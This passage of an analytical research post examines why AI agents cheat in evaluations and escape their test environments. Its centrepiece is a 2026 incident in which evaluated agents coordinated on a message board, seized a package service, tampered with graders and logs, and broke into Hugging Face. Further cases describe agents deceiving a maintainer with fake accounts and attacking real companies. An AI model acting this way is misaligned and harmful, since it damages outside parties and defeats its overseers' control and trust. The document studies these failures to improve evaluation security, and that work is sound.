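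A model's inclination to cheat can change while the task and the shortcut stay the same. *Breaking Bad* tests this by altering the pattern of activity that builds up inside a model when a task goes badly. On one impossible coding task, Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, cheated in 97% of runs. When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of this pattern, the rate fell to 39%. The model still recognised that no honest fix could satisfy the tests, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. On another task, adding the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern wasn't specific to cheating, since it was also high in runs that failed honestly.

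Instructions also affect inclination. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking in their games, all five models hacked less, but no ban eliminated it. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect overall, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when threatened.

A model may also take one kind of shortcut and avoid another, so a clean record on one kind is weak evidence about others. On Roth and colleagues' full set of games, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer file, but it exploited bugs in 28% of its runs on games that had them. GLM-5.1 read answer files in 10% of runs and an opponent's private instructions in 60%. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the Wordle bug, decided not to use it because that would break the rules, and then looked for the file with the secret word.

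An agent's expectations are the hardest of the three to isolate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker before it handed in an empty model file, so it had good grounds to expect a pass. The jump at five steps in Thaman's chains may have come from lower confidence that honest work would succeed. But most changes to an environment alter several things at once. Hiding the tests nearly ended cheating in ImpossibleBench, but it removed both the means to cheat and the information an agent would need to judge whether cheating would work. An experiment could separate these effects by changing only what the agent is told about the grader.

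An agent can misjudge whether a route to breaking the test environment would work. If it wrongly expects a route to work, it wastes budget and leaves traces in the transcript, but its score doesn't change. If it wrongly expects a working route to fail, the evaluation looks sound until a later agent judges the route correctly.

### When hacking is the skill under test

In most evaluations, the skill needed to do the task has little to do with the skill needed to break the environment. But Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that cheating and competence draw on the same ability in security evaluations, because these evaluations measure how well an agent finds and exploits weaknesses.

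An invented benchmark called BrokenBench illustrates this. An agent gets several programs inside a container, each with a known flaw, and has to identify the flaws. The answers are stored on the host. The agent discovers that the container can reach the software that manages containers on the host. It uses this access to read the answers and submits the right one for every program without analysing any of them.

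An agent that passes a cybersecurity test by breaking out of the test environment has shown real hacking skill, which is relevant to the field being tested in a way it would not be in a biology test. But the agent has not shown that it can find a subtle flaw in a program's source code, which the score is supposed to measure. A careful evaluator would record the breakout as a separate finding and treat the intended ability as unmeasured.

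Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the target. For example, an agent may find it easier to escape a container on an ordinary Linux machine than to find a flaw in cryptographic software that experts have checked thoroughly. The most demanding security evaluations are therefore the hardest to protect, because testing whether a model can break into very well-defended software requires an environment with even better defences, which evaluators will often have to build from ordinary components.

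As a rule for scores, requiring the environment to be more secure than the target is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A weaker environment doesn't distort the score if breaking it gives the agent neither an answer nor influence over the grader. A search for unknown flaws, for instance, has no answer file to steal, though the agent could still deceive whatever checks its findings. But an environment only slightly more secure than the target won't withstand an agent that fails at the target early and has most of its budget left.

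Abdelnabi and colleagues also distinguish inner protections, which constrain the agent's behaviour through its training, from outer protections, which are built into the environment. They say current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. These suit security evaluations especially poorly, because the evaluator asks the agent to think like an attacker. A model that readily attacks the target may not treat the surrounding system as off limits, while a model with strong reservations about hacking may score below its actual ability. Outer protections avoid this trade-off because they don't depend on how willing the agent is to attack.

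The comparison also goes out of date. As researchers publish new flaws, an unpatched sandbox becomes easier to escape, and published solutions make the answers to old challenges easier to look up. New models change both $E$ and $T$. After Claude Mythos Preview saturated SandboxEscapeBench, for example, an evaluator could no longer rely on an $E$ measured with an older model.

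## The July 2026 ExploitGym incident as a test of the comparison

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of the comparison between task hardness and environment hardness because many of the tasks probably had no solution and two reports, both published on August 26, describe in detail what the agents did instead. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

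### What ExploitGym asks of an agent

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026 with 898 tasks, each built around a real flaw that developers have since repaired (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Of the flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the Linux kernel. (The current public release contains 869 of the tasks, according to the newsletter kenhuangus.) The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to use these to build a working *exploit*, an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker shouldn't have.

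For each run, the harness generates a flag and stores it where the agent can read it only through such an attack. But a correct flag doesn't show how the agent broke in. Real software often has several flaws, and an unassigned one may be easier to exploit. In the published benchmark, a judge model therefore also reads the transcript and passes the run only if the attack used the assigned flaw.

With this check, GPT-5.5 got credit for only 120 of the 210 flags it captured, and Claude Mythos Preview for 157 of its 226. The judges seem reliable. On 58 runs that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, one judge model matched every label and the other got two wrong.

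Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because a flaw that can crash a program doesn't always let an attacker control it. Wang, Schiller and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't have a reference solution for every task because exploits are hard to write. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, they told the blogger abstatisticalconsulting that they think 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual software defences switched off.

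OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, as the researchers estimate, at least 269 should have remained unsolved. Their estimate may be too high. But Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version left out the judge, so it would have accepted a flag that an agent got by exploiting the wrong flaw. Some of the 700 tasks with a correct answer may therefore be impossible by the intended route, and some of the 198 may be possible but very hard.

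In the published runs, agents already reacted differently to tasks that seemed hopeless. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the flaw wasn't exploitable. A few agents reached the same conclusion and started searching the target for new flaws. That broke the rules of the task, but they stayed inside the software they had permission to attack.

Those agents had two hours per task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets, and many ran for several days. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and a short limit can hide ability. In the published study, Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours.

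### From a note in May to disclosure on July 21

OpenAI's ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents used a shared login to reach the package mirror, which was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service. They began misusing this service in the spring, during training. The table follows OpenAI's chronology.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file of its own to the package service, the earliest case OpenAI has found. |
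| May 8 | An agent in training gets a task that depends on online documents it can't open. It tries to reach the internet through the service and fails. |
| May 12–13 | An agent that needs a missing file leaves a note asking other agents for it. Others find such notes, and a message board develops. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access. |
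| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gain administrator control of the service. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and the run continues. |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down. OpenAI discovers the takeover, rebuilds the service and resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| July 8–9 | Agents get back onto the internet and start new message boards. Two take control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. |
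| July 10–13 | Agents use exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and copy four private code repositories. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| July 19–20 | Agents take over more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off an alert. OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and stops ExploitGym. |
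| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

The June 27 alert was the clearest missed chance to stop the agents. Responders had worked out that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then the agents had controlled the service for a day, and they kept control for another week. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

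After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research runs and blocked the routes the agents had used. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They seem to have treated the problem as a set of flaws in one piece of software. The tasks, the long budgets and a service that many agents could write to remained in place.

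The repairs worked for only a few hours after testing resumed. The first agents in the investigators' dataset started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and according to OpenAI's log, an agent reached an outside website at 00:06 on July 8. This three-hour gap is a poor estimate of environment hardness for a typical run, because it measures the first success among a very large number of agents. The model behind most of the activity had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed, so it may already have learned where to look.

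### Why agents didn't use the flags they could compute

The main message board began with an impossible task. Late on July 8, an agent concluded that its assigned flaw could not be exploited, because the program discarded the data the flaw affected. The agent left a note in the package service asking for ideas. Within an hour, another agent suggested that the flags were predictable. A third agent later captured a real flag from its target, and the flag matched the prediction.

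Within hours, agents on the board could produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. Wijk and colleagues believe any agent could have passed by submitting that flag, because OpenAI's grader didn't check where flags came from. For an agent that had read the board, environment hardness was close to zero. Solving the tasks was much harder. In the published runs, GPT-5.5 spent an average of about $35 per task and solved 13% of them.

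Many agents went on for days instead of submitting their flags and stopping, as they would have done if they simply took the easiest route that works. They thought submitting the flags would fail. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and their instructions said that an attack through any flaw other than the intended one would fail. They concluded that a model would search their transcripts for the first appearance of the flag. Agents that had already seen their computed flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

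The belief was wrong but reasonable, since the published benchmark includes the check and OpenAI had left it out only from its own version. The agents could not easily find this out, because an agent gets no score until it submits, and submitting ends its run.

An agent also had little to lose by continuing. Suppose it thinks there is a chance $c$ that the grader checks where the flag came from, and a chance $g$ that more work would reveal a way to fool that check. If it submits the computed flag immediately, it expects to pass with probability $1-c$. If it keeps working and submits the same flag only when nothing better turns up, it expects to pass with probability

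$$(1-c)+c\,g.$$

With $c$ at 90% and $g$ at 10%, continuing raises the chance from 10% to 19%. As long as the agent gains nothing by leaving budget unused and its experiments don't ruin the run, even a slight suspicion that the check exists is a reason to continue. The true value of $c$ was zero, so all of this work was unnecessary.

A score depends on how hard the environment is to break, but an agent acts on how hard it believes that to be. In this incident, a check that was described but not implemented led agents to avoid an easy route that would have spoiled some scores and take a harder one that harmed another company.

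Actually running the check would have protected the scores, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the agents would still have believed, now correctly, that the check was running. Removing every mention of the check might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have ended up with false passes and no sign that anything was wrong. An evaluator who adds a check on how agents got their answers should therefore expect stuck agents to look for a way around it, and should consider what else they can reach in the process.

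The agents tried to replace their targets with easier versions, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the grading. By July 13, none of these attempts had produced a general way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results that agents had planted in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, but OpenAI says no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

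Cooperating agents ran experiments that an agent working alone would have had no reason to try. Some arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had submitted, when it could no longer help them. Others risked breaking their own targets to test an idea for the group. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Tests of single agents would therefore have overestimated how hard the environment was to break, because they leave out shared discoveries and agents' willingness to fail to help others.

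It isn't clear how many agents submitted a computed flag. The investigators didn't study the final submissions closely, and they couldn't determine why many of the most active agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. At least one agent decided shortly before submitting that the computed flag was probably good enough. The scores from these runs are therefore suspect, even though most agents on the board distrusted the easy route.

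### Stealing answers or studying the grader

In July, the public understood the attack as theft of an answer key. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the models had broken into Hugging Face "to steal the answers" to a benchmark. One question in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) was how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

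OpenAI's August report keeps the original explanation, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, and hoped to find out from records of other ExploitGym runs that might be stored on Hugging Face.

The investigators' figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled their motives. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or transcripts of other runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as mainly seeking grader information or access and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

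The labels also overlap. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both motives, and an agent looking for transcripts might have wanted an answer, clues about the grader, or both. I would put little weight on the exact split.

The agents' situation is better evidence. They could already compute their flags, so stealing one would not have helped them, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. But they lacked a way to make a pass look honest. OpenAI's report supports this, since it describes agents tampering with their outputs to hide how they had got a flag.

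The right defence depends on the agents' motive. If they were looking for answers, the attack was an attempt at answer leakage, and keeping solutions off the internet would have removed the reason for it. If they were trying to reach the grader, the attack was preparation for grader gaming, and hiding the solutions would have changed little.

Both reports rule out a simple misunderstanding of the task. OpenAI calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Investigators checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for how agents viewed the attack. Agents often recognised that it was out of scope, and none concluded that it was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what agents did. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner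 because it regarded this as social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13 as the period the investigation would cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. This scope excluded the precursors in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims, so their work can't confirm OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks, training or safeguards.

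They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI supplied. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which covered around 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided many more. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers, by their estimate, a little over 90% of the activity on the main board. They discovered the planted tool results only on the third visit, which suggests that the earlier, narrower selection would have been misleading.

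OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. But it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so much of the evidence is paraphrased, and outsiders can't check the paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free model access. They admit that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

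The investigators' most serious criticism is of their own method. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis didn't make clear that an agent had deliberately made a malicious code change sound innocent. The investigators can't rule out that their AI analysts misled them on purpose.

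These limits most affect the claims about motives, which depend most on AI judgement, followed by the count of about 700 agents in the attack, which depends on an AI classifier. They matter less for the count of about 1,200 agents on the board, which rests largely on text searches, and for the timing of the main events, which also appears in OpenAI's logs.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

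OpenAI blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. Its report also describes training that rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and evaluations that ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. All of these could have contributed, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If OpenAI used the same models, safeguards and package service across the whole benchmark, none of those factors can explain the difference.

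The comparison can't separate an impossible task from one that is only very hard. It also mixes difficulty with time, because a stuck agent has the rest of its budget to find the board, while an agent that solves its task stops. Impossible tasks can't be a sufficient cause, since only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board.

OpenAI ran the agents at different levels of reasoning effort, and participation in the board rose with the level. Because OpenAI set the levels, this is better evidence than a comparison between agents that continued and agents that stopped on their own. But a longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board, even if it is no more inclined to cheat.

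About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show whether training for persistence made agents more likely to join the attack, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model. If about 95% of all the agents launched ran on the research model, then agents on the two models joined at about the same rate.

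The evidence on rewarded probing comes from OpenAI's review of its own training runs. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. The model plausibly carried this behavior into ExploitGym, but OpenAI has no otherwise identical model trained without those rewards to compare it with. The outside investigation didn't cover training.

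The package service gave the agents a way to communicate and a way out of their environment. After one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. This suggests that the board spread the attack, though most of its users were already looking for a shortcut when they came to it. Agents also found other places to exchange files, so removing the board alone might not have stopped them from communicating. OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment.

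Safeguards are the only factor OpenAI has varied in an experiment. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often models compromise outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the harness from OpenAI's coding product and that product's system prompt, which encourages models to stay within bounds. This is good evidence that the set-up matters, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, and doesn't say which models it tested or whether they solved fewer tasks honestly.

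OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. A test of hacking ability can't run with those filters on. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 couldn't make a single tool call on 88% of the tasks and made no progress towards an exploit on the rest. An instruction to stay within bounds wouldn't prevent the test from running, because an agent can follow it and still attack its assigned target.

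Evaluators could separate more of these causes by running one model on the same solvable and impossible tasks, with a fixed budget, in an isolated copy of the environment. They could change one thing at a time, such as whether agents can leave messages for each other, whether the prompt sets boundaries, or whether an agent may report that its task is impossible. By varying only what the agents read about the grader, they could measure how much of the effort came from the mistaken belief.

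## What other public incidents add

In the ExploitGym incident, agents could read each other's messages, so it is hard to tell how much the tasks alone contributed. Four other published cases help, because in most of them the agent worked alone.

### A broken hacking challenge in 2024

Before releasing o1-preview, an early reasoning model, OpenAI tested its hacking skills on challenges that required breaking into a target and retrieving a flag. In one run, the container holding the target failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed Docker's management service, which can start containers and read their logs. OpenAI (2024) reports in its September system card that the model briefly tried to work out why the target wouldn't start, then used the service to launch a new copy of the container in a way that revealed the flag.

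The model couldn't take the intended route in that run because the target wasn't running. The flag was genuine, so a grader that only compared strings would have credited the model with a break-in that never happened. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of normal systems administration, but noted that the model had gained more access after its goal proved impossible.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled* (2025), a paper on what AI safety can learn from cybersecurity, describes the incident more severely, as real-world reward hacking by a model that had "essentially escaped its testing environment". The model did get beyond the challenge, but OpenAI says its infrastructure stayed secure and didn't rely on the container or the virtual machine for security.

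OpenAI documented the case in its safety analysis for the release. OpenAI (2024) reported in its December system card for the finished o1 that it no longer saw such reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks. By then it had also updated its evaluation method, so the improvement may have come from the model, the evaluation or both.

### AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges

In July 2026 AISI compared an existing *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), the agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters (classifiers), as OpenAI had done for ExploitGym.

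AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The agent seems to have wrongly believed the project was connected to the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused the change.

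The agents misused access they were allowed to have and didn't breach any technical barrier. AISI says none tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, unlike in its earlier case of the unsolvable task. The prompt listed which networks were in scope and several systems that were not, but it didn't specify how agents could use the internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given an open network and no classifiers. Those conditions made the attacks possible but can't fully explain them, because AISI found no such actions in the other 112 runs.

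The task was solvable as designed, but in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this probably contributed to the unsanctioned actions, but agents also took such actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

None of this seems to have raised a score. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI's technical report found that Mythos 5 captured no flag in any run with unsanctioned behaviour. Vigilant people and online platforms' defences stopped some attempts, and other runs ended when the agent ran out of tokens. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have seen ordinary failures.

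AISI noticed the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had not been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, and might have gone unnoticed for longer if it hadn't needed Tor.

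By then, agents had also begun to help each other. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a model from another developer had left in public. Unlike the ExploitGym agents, these agents needed only a public website, so removing shared internal services won't stop agents from helping each other if they can still write to the internet.

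AISI can't yet say whether or when the agents understood that they were acting on real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a November study of the incident, includes a system prompt that tells the agent it is in a capture-the-flag competition, where targets are normally fictional.

AISI is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block actions.

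### Irregular's isolated tests with a live connection

The company Irregular tests AI developers' models for security risks before release. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario that measured whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's production database. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were told they had no internet access in Irregular's tests, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

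The fictional company in this scenario shared its name with a real web domain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It extracted login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. OpenAI reports that one of its models also exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target. Meta had a case too, which a spokesperson attributed to the same fault, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

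Anthropic has disclosed three further incidents in Irregular's tests. In one, Mythos 5 read in a fictional company's documents that staff install a particular software package. No such package existed, and Mythos 5 published a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database. In another, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 other systems and compromised one company's application. In the third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

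It isn't clear how many of these tasks were solvable. Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. But in a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had "no intended solution in its scope", which suggests that at least one of these tasks had none. Anthropic is also unsure whether the designers intended the package attack. If they did, Mythos 5 used the intended method, but on the real internet instead of the simulated one.

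Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts, starting two days after OpenAI disclosed the ExploitGym incident. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while preparing material for an investigation by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

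At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration, because the models had said they believed the real systems were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent clearly said the system was real in only about 1% of its actions.

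Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to say so, but didn't clearly change what it did. When told plainly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An agent whose prompt mistakenly says "no internet access" may therefore keep acting on that statement despite ordinary clues that it's wrong.

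Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and is expanding manual review of runs. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, in case someone has registered a matching domain. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, points out that Irregular also blamed human oversight and an obscure domain. He says rechecking would directly address only domains that became relevant later. Anthropic now sets security requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has added a misconfigured challenge with no solution in scope to its own pre-release tests. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stop conditions with outside testers.

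### Doors left open and doors forced

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark for repairing faults in running software services. They report that they left required submission criteria out of an earlier version of the tasks, and that an agent then ran its own code on the grading machine.

| Case | Ability under test | What gave way | Solvable as intended? | How it came to light | What the evaluator changed |
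|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | breaking into a target | an exposed management service | no, the target hadn't started | OpenAI's safety analysis for the release | evaluation method updated by December |
| AISI, 2026 | attacking simulated networks | no barrier; internet access was on, without rules for its use | yes, though some prompts suggested otherwise | alert about outgoing data | network controls, live monitoring, solvability checks |
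| Irregular, 2026 | multi-stage attacks on fictional companies | network isolation | doubtful for some tasks | search of old transcripts, for Anthropic's cases | evaluation disabled, names rechecked, more manual review |
| Incident-Arena, earlier tasks | repairing live services | separation between agent and grader | doubtful, since submission criteria were missing | work on earlier task versions | final tasks must pass with a reference fix and fail with no action |

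Most of these agents needed little skill to get out of their test environments. AISI's agents needed none, because the internet was open to them. Mythos 5 reached the internet within 30 actions in Irregular's environment. The exposed service in the o1 case resembles one of the easiest weaknesses Marchand and colleagues tested, a container that can send commands to Docker. But the agent in Incident-Arena had to build a working attack on another machine, and OpenAI's ExploitGym agents got out through a previously unknown flaw.

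Some of the attacks that followed were simple but long. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, but the runs in its four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 published its package after about 1,400 actions, many of them attempts to get an email account and a phone number. Its session timed out while it was preparing another package.

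Leaving the environment therefore took 30 actions, while more than 1,800 were not enough to complete the task. So an estimate of the effort needed to get an undeserved pass would have badly understated the danger to outside companies.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, warns that treating the 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as one kind of failure would lead to the wrong fixes. Fixing the flaw in the package service would not have helped Irregular, whose internet connection was already open. A check for unintended internet access would have caught Irregular's fault but not AISI's, because AISI's network was working as planned.

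### How far the difficulty of the task mattered

The role of difficulty is clearest in the o1 case. After failing to reach its target, the model turned to the management service and tried to diagnose the fault before taking the flag.

Two of Anthropic's incidents also began when an agent couldn't reach its simulated target. Irregular says attacks on the real domain usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run. One would expect this timing from agents that are stuck but still have budget left. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that letting an agent give up might sometimes be enough to prevent an attack.

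But Mythos 5 doesn't fit this pattern. It chose the package attack between its 60th and 69th actions, out of 1,881, so it hadn't exhausted the alternatives. AISI's evidence is mixed too, since agents misbehaved both with and without the faulty prompt. Comparing the rates of misbehavior with and without it would better show how much the apparent lack of a solution contributed.

Different models also behave very differently on the same task. Anthropic built a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The figure was roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

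### Counting incidents

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This roughly 1,900-fold difference is weak evidence of which environment was safer, because AISI counted unsuccessful attempts in runs that all had internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins in runs where its model might have had internet access. Irregular reports a third figure of fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations", but doesn't say how many it ran.

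The rate for a single model is uncertain as well. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI. Treating those runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but the true uncertainty is greater because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The number of incidents depends on how one counts them. Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue. Woodward replies that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's part alone could count as one misconfiguration, four incidents or seven runs.

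The cluster of disclosures in July and August 2026 doesn't show that such behaviour suddenly became more common. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look, and Anthropic found cases dating back to January. Developers that haven't searched their transcripts may have similar cases. But organisations are more likely to publish a dramatic break-in than thousands of uneventful runs.

All but one of these cases come from hacking tests, which ask an agent to attack something and often run without the usual safeguards, so their rates can't be applied to evaluations of programming or biology. Anthropic's larger search included many non-cyber evaluations, and its result suggests that incidents this severe are rare in them. However, the first stage of that search looked for signs of internet access, so it wasn't designed to find agents that tampered with their graders while offline.

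## Making the unintended routes harder

Evaluators can make an environment harder to break in five main ways. They can keep answers out of the agent's reach, grade the work where the agent can't tamper with the result, and use fresh machines so that one test or run doesn't affect another. They can also limit network access, which protects both the answers and other people's systems, and repair or remove impossible tasks so that agents have less reason to look for another way to pass. All five take effort, and most also make the test less realistic or hide some of what a model can do.

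### Which changes help most

Thaman tried four simple changes on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, one at a time and then together. The rates are averages over all models and tasks.

| Change | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 20% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% | 32% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 37% |
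| Strict checks on output, write-protected grading files | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

Task success was 83.2% before the changes and 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the original successes came from exploits, so most of the agents that lost these shortcuts must have been able to do the tasks without them.

If each change had removed its share of the exploits independently, about 1.3% would have remained. The combination left fewer, perhaps because an agent that finds one route closed sometimes takes another. Testing one fix at a time may therefore make each fix look less effective than it is when combined with the others.

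Thaman's original set-up followed common practice and had no planted weaknesses, so hardening might help ordinary benchmarks about as much. But the rules that count exploits detect only known kinds, so they could miss new ones. Thaman expects hardening to help less as models find subtler exploits.

Zheng and colleagues instead studied 419 past episodes of cheating, including failed attempts, from 178 tasks in three benchmarks. They worked out which episodes each measure would have made impossible by itself.

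| Measure | Affected tasks it would have fixed |
|---|---|
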